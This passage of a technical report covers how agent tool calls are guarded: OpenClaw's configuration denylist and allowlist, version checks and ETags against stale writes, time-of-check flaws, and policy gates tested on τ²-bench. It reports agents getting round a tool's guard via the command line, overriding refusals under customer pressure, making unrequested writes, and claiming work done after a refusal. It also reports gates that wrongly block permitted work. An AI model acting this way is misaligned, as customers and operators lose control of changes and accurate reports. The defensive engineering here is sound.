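The gateway's endpoint also serves the operator, who is allowed to make changes that the model isn't. OpenClaw's security guidance treats anyone who can modify the configuration as a trusted operator, while the second advisory says the model "is not a trusted principal". If the agent's tool calls the endpoint with the operator's authority, the endpoint can't distinguish the tool's requests from the operator's, so a denylist there would also have blocked operators from changing their own settings. OpenClaw's developers put the limit at the last point where a request could still be identified as coming from a model.

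This kind of limit applies only to changes made through the tool that enforces it. OpenClaw's documentation shows how to call `config.patch` from the command line, and its May 2026 guidance describes a default for single-operator setups that lets the agent run commands on the host without asking. An agent with that permission could probably have made the same change from the command line, bypassing the tool's guard.

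OpenClaw had an earlier, related problem on another route. GitLab's *GHSA-94pw-c6m8-p9p9* (2026), from 30 March, describes a chat command that wrote to the configuration without checking the caller's permission level. A client with ordinary write access could use it to change who was allowed to contact the agent, although `config.patch` correctly reserved such changes for administrators.

A separate agent identity, as described earlier, would be more reliable, because the endpoint itself could then apply the agent's narrower limits, as the Kubernetes rule above does. The same check would apply to every route that carried the agent's identity. The agent would also need to run without access to the operator's credentials or the configuration file, because it could use either to bypass the check.

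### What an allowlist costs

MITRE prefers allowlists to denylists because people notice omissions from them sooner. An entry missing from an allowlist blocks a legitimate request, and the user complains the same day, whereas one missing from a denylist leaves a setting open, and nobody notices until someone abuses it. OpenClaw came to the same conclusion after two advisories.

The objection is that an assistant is less useful if it can't do what its owner asks. Many people run OpenClaw to manage their software by chatting with it. After version 2026.4.23, an owner who asked the agent to change almost any other setting through that tool would get a refusal, even with no attacker involved.

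OpenClaw's later changes suggest that the objection had some merit. The release notes for OpenClaw *v2026.8.1* (2026) list a fix that allowlisted edits to the default model and explained refusals for protected paths. Allowlists ordinarily need such additions, and developers can make them one setting at a time.

OpenClaw then stopped letting agents write the configuration through the `gateway` tool. According to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, the tool can still read the configuration, but an agent that wants a change now sends a request to a separate system agent, which turns it into one of a fixed set of typed operations. A person must approve the exact proposal if the request came from a restricted session, but sessions with full access, which can be the default, apply permitted changes without asking.

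This restores most of what the allowlist removed, but it also restores some of the risk in full-access sessions. If planted text steers the model there, no person sees the proposal before it takes effect, leaving only the limits on each operation as protection. Owners can set `tools.openclaw.autoApproveChanges` to false to require approval everywhere. In another copy of OpenClaw's documentation, an operator must approve every change that an agent delegates, so the rule appears to vary between releases.

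An allowlist can also permit more than it seems to. Depending on which prompt settings the April version allowed, the agent could have saved a planted instruction to its standing instructions, where it would have remained after the conversation ended. Letting the agent answer in group chats without a mention would expose it to more text from strangers. Developers should judge each entry by what a hostile author could do with it rather than how often users ask for it.

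## Updates based on an out-of-date copy

Booking 24 is at version 7, with two guests and a price of 1000. Okafor asks for a third guest, and the assistant reads the booking. While the model is working, a receptionist raises the price to 1200, which takes the booking to version 8. The assistant then submits the version 7 record with one value altered:

| Field | Base copy *b* (version 7) | Stored state *s* (version 8) | Submitted record *r* |
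|---|---|---|---|
| `guests` | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| `price` | 1000 | 1200 | 1000 |

An unchecked server saves *r*, so the booking gains its third guest but the price falls back to 1000. This is a lost update. The unchecked handler shown earlier makes the loss harder to trace because it adds one to the submitted counter. The new record is therefore labelled version 8, the same as the receptionist's, so comparing version numbers later won't distinguish the two.

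If the server compares *r* with *s*, it finds that *D(s, r)* is {`guests`, `price`}. Okafor may not change the price, so the server refuses the call with "You may not change: price". The new price stays in place, but the stated reason for the refusal is wrong. The log appears to show a customer trying to cut a bill, and the assistant may tell Okafor the same thing. If a receptionist had asked for the third guest, the server would have overwritten the new price with the old one, because receptionists may change prices.

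The change that the assistant meant to make is *D(b, r)*, which is {`guests`}. The receptionist's change is *D(b, s)*, which is {`price`}. The server's diff mixes the two:

*D(s, r) ⊆ D(b, r) ∪ D(b, s)*

If a field has different values in *s* and *r*, at least one of those values differs from the one in *b*. A server that has only *s* and *r* can't determine which.

### Why agents leave a longer gap

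People also cause lost updates, for example by leaving a form open over lunch and then saving it. An agent has a gap between reading and writing even when nobody steps away, because the model has to run between the two calls. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) reports an average of 1.7 seconds between two dependent tool calls in a simulated Slack workspace. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts a single reasoning step at 5 to 15 seconds for agents that operate a web browser. Other tool calls lengthen the gap, and so does waiting for the user. If the assistant asks Okafor to confirm the third guest and Okafor replies after dinner, the base copy is hours old.

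The old copy also stays in the conversation. According to *CoAgent* (2026), a paper on coordinating several agents, a model keeps treating a value it has read as current until something makes it read the value again or informs it of the change. An assistant that read booking 24 in the morning can base three separate updates on that copy in the afternoon.

Collisions are more likely when several agents work on the same data. In a small test in *S-Bus* (2026), four agents wrote to one shared entry at the same time, and the server kept whichever write came last. In all 20 trials, at least one agent's work was lost without an error. The setup made this result nearly inevitable, so it is weak evidence of how often real agents collide.

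### Three ways to keep the price rise

A version check makes a write succeed only if the record hasn't changed since the caller read it. In the hotel's handler it takes two lines, after the server has loaded the booking and checked that Okafor may act on it:

```python
if r["version"] != s["version"]:
    return {"saved": False, "reason": "The booking changed after you read it"}
```

The assistant submitted version 7, but the stored version is 8, so the handler stops without saving. The assistant reads the booking again and sends three guests at 1200 with version 8, which the server saves as version 9. The version check has to come before the field comparison, or the server would still report a forbidden price change when the real problem is an old copy.

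A partial update avoids this particular collision without a version number. The assistant sends `{ "id": 24, "guests": 3 }`, and the server leaves the price at 1200.

A three-way comparison uses *b*, *s* and *r* together, as version-control software does when two people have edited the same file:

```python
def merge(b, s, r):
    merged, conflicts = dict(s), set()
    for f in b.keys() | s.keys() | r.keys():
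        old = b.get(f, MISSING)
        now = s.get(f, MISSING)
        new = r.get(f, MISSING)
        if new == old or new == now:
            continue                # the caller changed nothing here
        if now != old:
            conflicts.add(f)        # both sides changed it differently
        elif new is MISSING:
            del merged[f]
        else:
            merged[f] = new
    return merged, conflicts
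```

For `price`, the submitted value equals the base value, so the function keeps the stored 1200. For `guests`, only the assistant made a change, so the function uses the assistant's value of 3. There are no conflicts, and the merged record has 3 guests and a price of 1200.

The three designs give different results when the new value depends on the old one. Suppose a receptionist asks an assistant to take 10% off a price. The model reads 1000 and works out 900, while a colleague raises the price to 1200. The correct discounted price is now 1080.

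| Server's design | Okafor asks for a third guest | A receptionist asks for 10% off |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Three guests at 1000 | 900 |
| Comparison with the stored record only | Refused as a forbidden price change | 900 |
| Version check | Refused, then three guests at 1200 | Refused, then 1080 if the model recalculates |
| Partial update without a version | Three guests at 1200 | 900 |
| Three-way comparison | Three guests at 1200 | Refused as a conflict over the price |

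A partial update can't help with the discount because both people changed the same field. The hotel could give staff a tool that takes the percentage and has the server apply it to the stored price, so the calculation doesn't use an old price.

The three-way comparison refuses fewer harmless writes than a version check, but it can produce a record that nobody chose. The receptionist may have set the price to 1200 for two guests. If the price depends on the number of guests, the server should treat the two fields as a unit and report a conflict when different people change them.

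The server also needs a trustworthy *b*, which it can get by keeping old versions and looking up number 7 when a submission refers to it. If the server accepted a base copy from the agent, a false copy could hide a conflict, for example by giving 1200 as the price that the agent had read. A false copy still couldn't get a forbidden change through, as long as the server compares the merged record with *s* and checks the difference against *W(p, s)*.

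If the hotel can't change the server, the application that runs the agent can save the result of each read, compute *D(b, r)* itself and send only those fields. This prevents accidents, but anyone who calls the server directly bypasses it.

### ETags, version numbers and hashes

The web has had a standard version check for many years. The current text is in the HTTP standard edited by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke (2022), known as RFC 9110. A server labels each version of a resource with an ETag, a short string in a response header, and a client that wants to update the resource sends the string back in a header called `If-Match`:

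```http
GET /v1/bookings/24

200 OK
ETag: "k3f9"

PATCH /v1/bookings/24
If-Match: "k3f9"

{ "price": 900 }
```

If the receptionist's colleague has changed the booking in the meantime, the current ETag is no longer `"k3f9"` and the server returns 412, Precondition Failed. According to http.dev's reference page *If-Match*, the client should then fetch the resource again, reapply its change to the current state and submit with the new tag. Resending the original request would fail every time.

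Unless the server requires the check, a caller that skips it can overwrite updates made by callers that use it. *Concurrency control*, the API standard of the Welsh health service (GIG Cymru), therefore has servers return 428 (Precondition Required) when the header is missing.

Some servers ignore the `If-Match` header. The standard requires a server to evaluate the condition before carrying out the request, and Kistler (2025) asked the HTTP working group how ignoring the header fits with that requirement. In the same discussion, Strauss pointed out that servers vary widely in age and complexity and that some never generate an ETag. A developer who relies on `If-Match` should test it by sending an old tag and confirming that the server refuses the request.

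An ETag is also valid for only one address and one form of the data. Jurkovikj (2026), in *HTTP Profile for Conditional Updates to Shared Resource State (Agentic State Transfer)*, describes an article that a site offers both as a web page and as structured data. An agent that reads one and edits the other has no valid ETag for its update. The document, which is an individual proposal and not a standard, would require each application to name one address whose ETag covers the whole record. It would also require the server to compare ETags and save the change in one indivisible step on every route that can change the record, including background jobs and administrators' tools. Otherwise two callers could both pass the check and then both write.

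GitHub uses a hash for the same purpose. To replace a file through its *REST API endpoints for repository contents*, a caller must supply `sha`, the hash of the file being replaced. Every read of the file returns this hash, and the documentation lists 409 Conflict among the possible responses to an update. An agent can't overwrite an existing file by leaving the hash out.

### How a tool can lose the version

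The booking API may support all this while the agent's tools throw it away:

```python
def get_booking(booking_id):
    return api.get(f"/bookings/{booking_id}").json()

def set_price(booking_id, price):
    api.patch(f"/bookings/{booking_id}", json={"price": price})
    return "Booking updated"
```

The API sends the ETag in a header, but the first function returns only the body. The second never sends `If-Match`, so the API applies the price to whatever version it has. *The Dual-Writer Race*, a tianpan.co blog post for agent developers, describes the same fault in calendar tools. Google Calendar and Microsoft's equivalent both attach an ETag to each event, but the post reports that almost nobody passes it through. If a user moves a meeting while the agent is planning, the agent can then move it somewhere else and report success.

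The ETag that `set_price` sends has to come from the read that the model used. If `set_price` instead fetches the latest ETag just before it writes, the condition almost always holds, because the tag is a fraction of a second old, but the price still comes from the old copy. OpenClaw's tool did this when it filled in a missing `baseHash`.

An alternative is to show the version number to the model and have the model send it back. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*. They had small models propose 3,456 operations, such as restarting a job or deleting a file, and ran each proposal against a PostgreSQL database under different checks. In many runs, they changed the record between the model's read and its write. An unsafe write followed 4.9% of the decisions when the check used the version number that the model had written, and none when it used the number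 that the surrounding software had recorded at the read.

The failures came from models that miscopied the version number. Phi-4-mini gave a version other than the one it had been shown in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its decisions ended in an unsafe write. The Qwen and Gemma models copied faithfully and stayed at or below 1.1%. A wrong number usually causes a refusal. But if the model writes 8 instead of 7, and someone else's change has meanwhile raised the record's version to 8, the check passes even though the model never saw that version. Larger models should make this mistake less often. A random tag such as `"k3f9"` would also help, since a miscopied tag would almost never match the current one.

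The safer design keeps the tag out of the model's hands:

```python
tags = {}

def get_booking(chat, booking_id):
    response = api.get(f"/bookings/{booking_id}")
    tags[chat, booking_id] = response.headers["ETag"]
    return response.json()

def set_price(chat, booking_id, price):
    tag = tags.get((chat, booking_id))
    if tag is None:
        return {"saved": False, "reason": "Read the booking first"}
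    response = api.patch(f"/bookings/{booking_id}",
                         json={"price": price}, headers={"If-Match": tag})
    if response.status_code == 412:
        return {"saved": False,
                "reason": "The booking changed after you read it",
                "current": get_booking(chat, booking_id)}
    response.raise_for_status()
    tags[chat, booking_id] = response.headers["ETag"]
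    return {"saved": True}
```

The application fills in `chat`, which identifies the conversation. MCP has no sessions, so the simplest place to store the tags is the application that runs the model. The agent's own save creates a new version, so without the second-to-last line, the agent's next edit to the same booking would fail.

### What the agent does after a refusal

A tool that detects a conflict could reread the booking, apply the same price and save without telling the model. The tianpan.co post calls this hidden retry the worst choice, because it brings back the overwriting that the check was meant to prevent. The post recommends returning the conflict to the model as the tool's result, so that the model can plan again or ask the user.

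Even then, a model may repeat the old request. Once `set_price` has returned the current booking, the stored tag is up to date, and a second call with 900 will succeed. The check has forced a new read but not a new calculation. Zheng and colleagues measured how often models try again after a refusal, using cases in which no retry was safe:

| What the model received | Tried again |
|---|---|
| Notice that the version had changed, with a possibly outdated copy | 48.2% |
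| The same notice, with the current record | 26.6% |
| Notice that a required condition no longer held, with the current record | 5.2% |
| Notice of which condition failed and its current value | 1.6% |

After the second kind of notice, Llama-3.2-3B tried again in 86.7% of cases and Qwen3-4B in 1.2%. All four models were small, so the rates may not apply to current ones, but the hotel can easily send a specific message such as "The price is now 1200; you read 1000", which is better than "version conflict".

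STORM is a system that lets several agents edit the same files. According to *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026), when STORM refuses an agent's edit, it returns the current file, the changes since the agent last read it, and a list of other files the agent has read that have since changed. It also briefly reserves the file for that agent, which stops two agents from repeatedly invalidating each other's work.

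Nanonets, which offers a platform for building agents, includes a version check in the tool its agents use to store records. According to Nanonets' *Update Data Store*, a write can include `expected_version`, and the store applies the write only if the record is still at that version. A value of 0 means the record must not exist yet. If the check fails, the tool returns `write_applied: false` with the current record, as an ordinary result, not an error.

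Whether an agent needs the version depends on how the developer has configured the record type. In the default `merge` mode, omitted fields keep their values, so Okafor's third guest and the receptionist's price rise would both survive. If two callers change the same field, the later write overwrites the earlier one unless it carries a version. In `replace` mode, the submitted document replaces the whole record, so any omitted field is deleted. Nanonets tells the agent never to fill in the fields it wants to keep by copying them from the conversation, which may be out of date. This is sensible, but it depends on the model following the instruction. `expected_version` is optional in both modes, and requiring it would make `replace` safer.

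Nanonets also treats a refusal as final. The agent must carry on without asking the user, and it may retry only if its instructions explicitly call for overwriting the newer value. This suits background jobs, where the newer record is usually the better one, but it would work badly for the hotel. If Okafor's assistant sent a version along with the number of guests, an unrelated price change would cause the update to be refused, and Okafor might arrive with a third guest the hotel wasn't expecting.

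Refusals of this kind could be common in busy systems, because a version check refuses a write after any change to the record, relevant or not. In Zheng and colleagues' scripted tests, a version check blocked 80% of the writes that would have been safe despite a simultaneous change, because the tests were designed so that four-fifths of the harmless changes touched the record itself. In a timed test with 16 programs constantly changing records, needless refusals rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of all attempts as the share of harmless changes grew from 10% to 70%. Few hotel bookings change that often, but for records that do, a three-way comparison or a condition on only the facts that matter would refuse fewer writes.

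### When a checked fact stops being true

An out-of-date copy can cause a lost update, which overwrites someone else's change, and it can also make the agent's own action wrong. Suppose the assistant finds a free room on 12 December, another customer books it, and the assistant then moves Okafor's stay to that date. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw. In the classic case, a program checks whether a user may write to a file and then opens the file by name, but an attacker swaps the file between the two steps.

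Lilienthal and Hong presented the first study of this flaw in agents that use language models. They started from AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks, and dropped the prompt injection tasks and those with fewer than two tool calls, which left 66. They examined each task's correct sequence of calls by hand and found that in 56 of the 66, a later call assumed that something read earlier was still true. This shows how common the pattern is, but nobody changed any data between the calls, so it isn't a rate of successful attacks.

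They tried three countermeasures with GPT-4o as the agent's model:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage checking first and acting later reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor watched for risky pairs of tools, which GPT-4o had labelled from the tools' descriptions. It caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% of those in the agent's plans.
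- Fusing two risky tools into one call cut the average gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

Together, the measures reduced the share of executed runs containing the flaw from 12% to 8%. The 12% looks low given that 55 of the 66 plans were vulnerable. It probably counts only the runs the monitor flagged, since 14% of 55 is about eight runs, or 12% of 66. The fused tool is the most useful of the three measures because it removes the model from the gap between the read and the write. The hotel's `change_guest_number` works the same way, loading, checking and saving in a single call. The read and the write must also share a transaction to close the gap completely. Fusing doesn't help when the model has to think about what it has read before choosing an action.

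Jiang and colleagues then tested browser agents, which read a web page, decide what to do and click. In one test, the agent should buy a ticket only if it costs $600 or less. The page shows $500 when the agent reads it, then changes to $700 before the agent clicks, leaving the button in the same place. All ten open-source agents failed at least some of the 14 cases. Agents that select page elements by identifier mostly avoided misplaced clicks when the layout moved, but every agent failed when a price or a time limit changed.

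One defence was code that recorded every change to the page while the model was planning, and cancelled the action if there were any. In tests on one agent, it stopped all 14 cases and shortened the gap from about 10 seconds to 0.13, though it may cancel actions needlessly on pages whose adverts keep refreshing. Warning the model in its instructions that pages can change made no measurable difference. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers should let an agent submit a precondition with an action, as `If-Match` already does for an API. An agent is therefore better protected today if it can use the API instead of the web page.

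There is still little research on this. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, lists only these two papers under the heading.

### A current copy is not a permission

The version check on booking 24 wouldn't detect that the room was no longer available, because room availability is stored in a different record. Zheng and colleagues found the same limit with five hazards that they had left out of their original rules. The version check stopped the three that changed the target record and missed the two that changed something else. Those two were a new reference to a file that the agent was about to delete and a shared quota that had run out. STORM covers part of this gap by checking everything the agent has read, not only the file it is changing.

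The caller's permissions may also change while the record stays the same. In one of Zheng and colleagues' setups, the software checked with a separate service whether the action was authorised, then wrote to the database without checking again. When the researchers revoked the authorisation between those two steps, the write still went through, and 9.1% of that setup's scripted decisions ended in unsafe writes.

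An update can be based on a current copy and still not be allowed. If Okafor's assistant reads version 8 and immediately sends it back with a price of 1, the versions match and the check passes. GitHub's `sha` works the same way, because a caller with the right hash and write access can replace the file with any content. Jurkovikj's proposal does not define authorisation policy, so a server that follows it still needs *W(p, s)* to decide which fields the caller may change.

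## Enforcing business rules when the write arrives

Suppose each booking now has the fields `paid` and `refunded`, and receptionists may change `refunded`. A receptionist asks the hotel's assistant to refund Okafor 100 for a broken shower, but the model writes 10000 to `refunded`. The write passes the checks on the record, the fields and the version, so the hotel pays out ten times what Okafor paid for the stay.

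Field permissions can't catch this because *D(s, r) ⊆ W(p, s)* tests which fields change, whatever their new values. It also allows changes that make no sense for the record's present state. A receptionist may set `status` to `cancelled`, which is right for a stay next week and wrong for one that ended yesterday. Both cases need a test that compares *s* with *s′*, the record as it would stand after the write:

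```python
NEXT_STATUS = {
    "confirmed": {"checked_in", "cancelled"},
    "checked_in": {"checked_out"},
}

def check_rules(s, new):
    if not s["refunded"] <= new["refunded"] <= s["paid"]:
        raise ValueError(f"Total refunds must be between {s['refunded']} and {s['paid']}")
    if new["status"] != s["status"]:
        if new["status"] not in NEXT_STATUS.get(s["status"], set()):
            raise ValueError(f"A booking cannot go from {s['status']} to {new['status']}")
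```

The handler that compares the two records can call `check_rules(s, proposed)` just before it saves. The first rule limits the total refunded to the stored `paid`. Checking each refund separately would allow two refunds of 600 on a payment of 1000. If the rule used the proposed `paid`, a caller with permission to change both fields could raise the payment and the refund in one write. The second rule lists the statuses that may follow each status. No status may follow `checked_out`, so nobody can cancel a finished stay.

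The constraint `CHECK (refunded <= paid)` keeps refunds from exceeding the amount paid, whichever program writes to the table. PostgreSQL evaluates such a constraint on the new row alone, so the rule about statuses needs a trigger like `guard_booking`. Other rules depend on the server's clock, such as free cancellation until the day before arrival, or on a second record, such as a guest limit based on how many people the room sleeps. The server has to look up this information itself instead of taking it from the model.

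### An airline that leaves the rules to the agent

Researchers have tested rules like these mostly on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations in which a language model plays the customer. The agent's instructions include the company's policy, and its tools can read and change the company's database. The benchmark compares the final database with the correct one and checks whether the agent told the customer what it should have.

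The airline part has 50 tasks and six write tools, which book and cancel trips, change flights, bags and passengers, and issue compensation certificates. In 24 of the tasks, the agent should change nothing. The policy allows a cancellation only if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer's insurance covers the reason. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) point out in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* that the policy document includes two warnings that the booking API doesn't check the cancellation rules. If the agent cancels an ineligible trip, the call succeeds.

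Zhang and colleagues added a policy gate, code that tests each tool call against written rules and refuses the call if it breaks one. Every tool call in the benchmark passes through one method, so they replaced that method with a version that checked writes against 16 rules and the current database. The agent received a refusal as an ordinary tool error. Qwen3-235B, the model that ran the agent, had drafted the rules from the policy text in a single call. The rules gave the right answer on 32 of the researchers' 33 handwritten test cases. The rules omitted the ban on paying for a flight change with a travel certificate.

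The researchers compared four versions of the agent, with 100 episodes (runs of a task) for each. All four had the full policy in their instructions, and the first had nothing more. In the second, each record the agent read came with the relevant facts, such as the age of the booking, and a list of the rules that already forbade a write. In the third, the software returned a forbidden write once with the reason, but ran it if the agent sent the identical call again. The fourth had the gate.

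| What the agent had besides the policy | Tasks passed | Episodes with a wrongful write | Executed writes that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39% | 54 | 26 |
| Facts and rules shown with each record | 52% | 38 | 4 |
| A refusal that it could override | 49% | 44 | 8 |
| The gate | 54% | 35 | 0 |

The gate blocked 33 calls in 24 episodes. Fourteen were ineligible cancellations, eight were compensation payments of the wrong amount, and six were changes to basic-economy bookings. The pass rate rose by 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 26, and wrongful episodes fell by 19.

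Most of the gain in tasks passed came without enforcement. The three versions with extra help lie within each other's margins of error, so this experiment can't show that the gate completes more tasks than displaying the rules does. Displaying the rules also spared the agent some lookups that the gated agent had to do. The clear difference is in the last column. After 9 of 30 overridable refusals, the agent sent the same call again, and eight of those calls ran while still breaking a rule. This usually happened when the simulated customer pressed the agent. In one case, the customer mentioned a colleague's promise, and the agent cancelled "as a goodwill gesture".

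### Writes that break no rule

With the gate in place, no executed write broke any of the 16 rules, but 35 of 100 episodes still contained a wrongful write, which Zhang and colleagues defined as one that the task's correct solution didn't include. In 14 of the 35, the agent made an extra write, in 14 it called the right tool with wrong details, and in 7 it did both.

Some of the extra writes broke no rules, but nobody had asked for them. The clearest examples come from τ²-bench's telecom tasks, where Qwen3-235B made writes outside the correct solution in 54% of 114 episodes, most often by switching on roaming that the customer didn't need. All of those writes were permitted, so a gate that checks only stored data would not have blocked them. For the same reason, `check_rules` would let the assistant refund Okafor 100 that nobody had promised.

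This also explains why the gate did not measurably help a second model. Qwen3.6-35B passed 73.0% of its airline episodes without the gate and 75.5% with it, a difference well within chance. It had attempted a forbidden write in only 7 of 200 episodes, compared with 24 of 100 for Qwen3-235B. In most of its wrongful episodes, it made a call that the policy allowed but used the wrong flights, payment method or passenger details. A model's size did not predict how often it attempted forbidden writes. The rate was 3% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B and 24% for GPT-4.1-mini.

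A gate could also refuse any write that the customer's latest message didn't ask for. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a simulated procurement project, where an agent carries out steps such as selecting a vendor in a required order. When a user asked Qwen3.6-35B for a step that wasn't ready, it often ran the earlier steps itself and then the requested one. The stricter gate stopped this, and successful episodes rose from 44 to 48 out of 50, though a gain this small could be chance.

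The stricter gate needs a second model call to match each message to a step, and that match can be wrong. In a related test where another model reworded the users' requests, the matcher's accuracy fell from 100% to about 98%. Success behind an ordinary gate fell much further, from 100% to 78%, because the software turned each wrong match into a wrong instruction, which the agent followed.

The timing of a refusal matters too. When the gate reported refusals only on the next turn, 70 of 86 replies from Qwen3.6-35B read as though the work was done. When the notice came in the same turn, none of 89 did. The hotel's handler raises its error immediately, so the model receives the refusal before it answers Okafor.

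### Turning a policy document into rules

Qwen3-235B's rules blocked none of the 49 writes in the benchmark's correct airline solutions. When the researchers had a model recompile the same policy using the rule vocabulary from before their audit, the new rules blocked 10 of the 49. The audit had also removed a rule against cancelling partly flown trips because the benchmark's solutions contradict it, even though the policy tells the agent not to help in that case.

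Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured what goes wrong when a model extracts rules from text. They work for a company, Corners, that keeps its software private but has published every rule it enforced. Their compiler runs Gemma 4 26B over the policy five times, keeps the rules that most runs agree on, and checks each candidate against the list of tools and their arguments. It produced 79 candidate rules for the airline and 53 for an online shop, τ²-bench's retail part. The checks found these defects:

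| Defect | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the very tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands the customer's confirmation for a mere lookup | 5 | 0 |
| The rule depends on an argument that its tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| No tool in the system could ever satisfy the rule | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool and the compiler can't narrow it | 11 | 2 |

The four retail cases came from a sensible instruction to identify the customer first. The rule made from it blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer, including the two lookups needed to do so, so no conversation could have got past that point. After the compiler had repaired or rejected the defective candidates and merged duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. In a separate test without any of the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

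A rule can pass all these checks and still mean the opposite of the policy. τ²-bench's telecom policy tells the agent to make sure a bill is overdue before it sends a payment request. The compiler turned this into a ban on sending the request while a bill is overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying recorded conversations from an agent without a gate. In conversations that had ended correctly, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. A developer with logs of an existing agent can run the same test before switching a gate on.

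Yu and colleagues measured the effect with a separate set of rules they had written by hand. The share of writes that broke one of those rules fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on the retail tasks. The airline figures need some caution because the ungated agent made 353 writes and the gated one 116, and because the starting figure is 36.8% under a looser reading of the confirmation rule, in which one yes covers several announced changes. Success on a single attempt rose from 39.2% to 47.6% on the airline tasks and fell from 52.4% to 50.2% on the retail tasks, but either change could be due to chance. The airline gain was statistically clear over two to four repeated attempts.

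Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 involved two policy clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules. Such omissions are easy to overlook, as with OpenClaw's denylist. The airline gate also blocked an action that the policy allows. Basic-economy customers can't change their flights but can upgrade their cabin, and the gate refused upgrades because both actions use the same tool. The hand-written rules contained the same error, so comparing the two sets couldn't reveal it.

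A formally verified gate can still enforce rules that differ from the written policy. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 rules for all three parts of τ²-bench in Lean 4, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs. They proved that their gate admits a call only when the rules' logical definition allows it, and that it refuses when data is missing. But a model drafted the rules and people corrected them, and the proof doesn't establish that they match the airline's document.

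Their agents ran on five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data without the gate and none with it. When the gate reported only that a call had not run, task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9%. When it also named the broken rule and gave a hint, success was 70.9%, not a significant drop, and agents sent fewer blocked calls. Sankar and colleagues also used Lean to search for a permitted version of each refused call. It found one for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by a wrong value, mostly by sending a refund to the original payment method. They ran this search after the conversations had ended, so no agent has yet used its results.

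### Rules that depend on the conversation

A server can check the hotel's refund rule with nothing but its own data. Many of τ²-bench's rules need something else:

| Rule | What a program needs to check it |
|---|---|
| A reservation can have at most five passengers | The submitted call |
| A customer can add checked bags but not remove them | The stored and the proposed reservation |
| A customer can return an order only after delivery | The stored order |
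| A customer can cancel within 24 hours of booking | The stored booking time and the server's clock |
| The agent must identify the customer first | A log of earlier calls |
| Insurance allows cancellation only for covered reasons | The reason the customer gives in the chat |
| The customer must confirm the details before a write | The conversation |

The last two rows are the problem. The server could add a `reason` argument to its cancellation tool, but the model would fill it in, and could enter whichever reason passes if a customer pressured it.

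Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, estimate that about two thirds of the airline's requirements are procedural and can't be enforced by checking arguments alone. Fewer than that need the conversation, because their count includes looking up a record before changing it, which can be checked against a log of calls. The rules that do need the conversation still caused most refusals in Yu and colleagues' tests, where the rule about the customer's confirmation alone accounted for 61% of the airline gate's refusals and 84% of the retail gate's.

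PolicyGuard uses a second model to verify each write. Before the write runs, the verifier reads the conversation, the policy and a checklist for the tool, then either allows the call or returns the missing step to the agent. In tests by Kang and colleagues, PolicyGuard raised the share of airline tasks that an agent completed in all four attempts from 46% to 58% with GPT-5.4, from 72% to 78% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 60% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A version of the GPT-5.4 verifier without access to the dialogue allowed none of the writes that customers needed in 104 runs. Kang and colleagues also tested ToolGuard, which uses ordinary code to check only the call's arguments. It improved GPT-5.4's results, but Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 72% to 58% because the guards blocked too many legitimate writes.

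A verifier that runs only on writes misses earlier mistakes, such as a skipped diagnosis. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) turns each policy into a flowchart and has a model track the agent's position in it and suggest the next step. With GPT-5.4, the share of tasks completed in all four attempts rose from 42% to 62% on average over the three domains. In telecom, where the policy prescribes long sequences of repair steps, it rose from 19% to 61%. PolicyGuide intercepts only the first unauthorised write after each customer message, so an agent that immediately repeats the write gets through.

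A conventional program can also search the conversation for particular facts. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which records an agent's messages, tool calls and results, and evaluates rules over them in Datalog, a database query language. FORGE's airline rules extract the customer's stated reason for cancelling from the text, while its retail rules use stored facts such as the order's original payment method. Kang and colleagues object that an earlier version of the airline rules matched keywords and would miss a paraphrase.

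Using a model as the judge avoids the paraphrase problem but takes more time and computation. Yu and colleagues rebuilt a verifier like PolicyGuard and compared it with their gate. Success rates didn't differ significantly, but the verifier made 347 extra model calls over 250 conversations and lengthened them by 74% on average. The gate decided in about three microseconds. A cheaper verifier model did significantly worse than the gate.

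The verifier also reads the conversation, which an attacker may have influenced, whereas `check_rules` reads only records. Kang and colleagues report that PolicyGuard's refusals held up under three kinds of adversarial test. Enforcing a model's judgement can do harm, as Zhang and colleagues found on PM-Bench, which tests whether an agent remembers to do things at the right moment over a simulated week. Their gate refused any action that a model judged not yet due. With Qwen3.6-35B, it refused about 22 actions per run, 17 of which were due, and the score fell from 0.63 to 0.55.

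The table below gives the share of τ²-bench attempts that succeeded with and without each gate. The studies used different simulated customers, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Gate | What decides | Agent's model | Tasks | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' gate | 16 rules on stored data | Qwen3-235B | Airline | 39.0% | 54.0% |
| NOMOS | Rules on stored data and the customer's messages | Gemma 4 26B | Airline | 39.2% | 47.6% |
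| FORGE | Datalog rules over the recorded history | Average of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Airline | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| FORGE | The same | The same | Retail | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| PolicyGuard | A model that reads the dialogue | GPT-5.4 | Airline | 64.0% | 71.0% |
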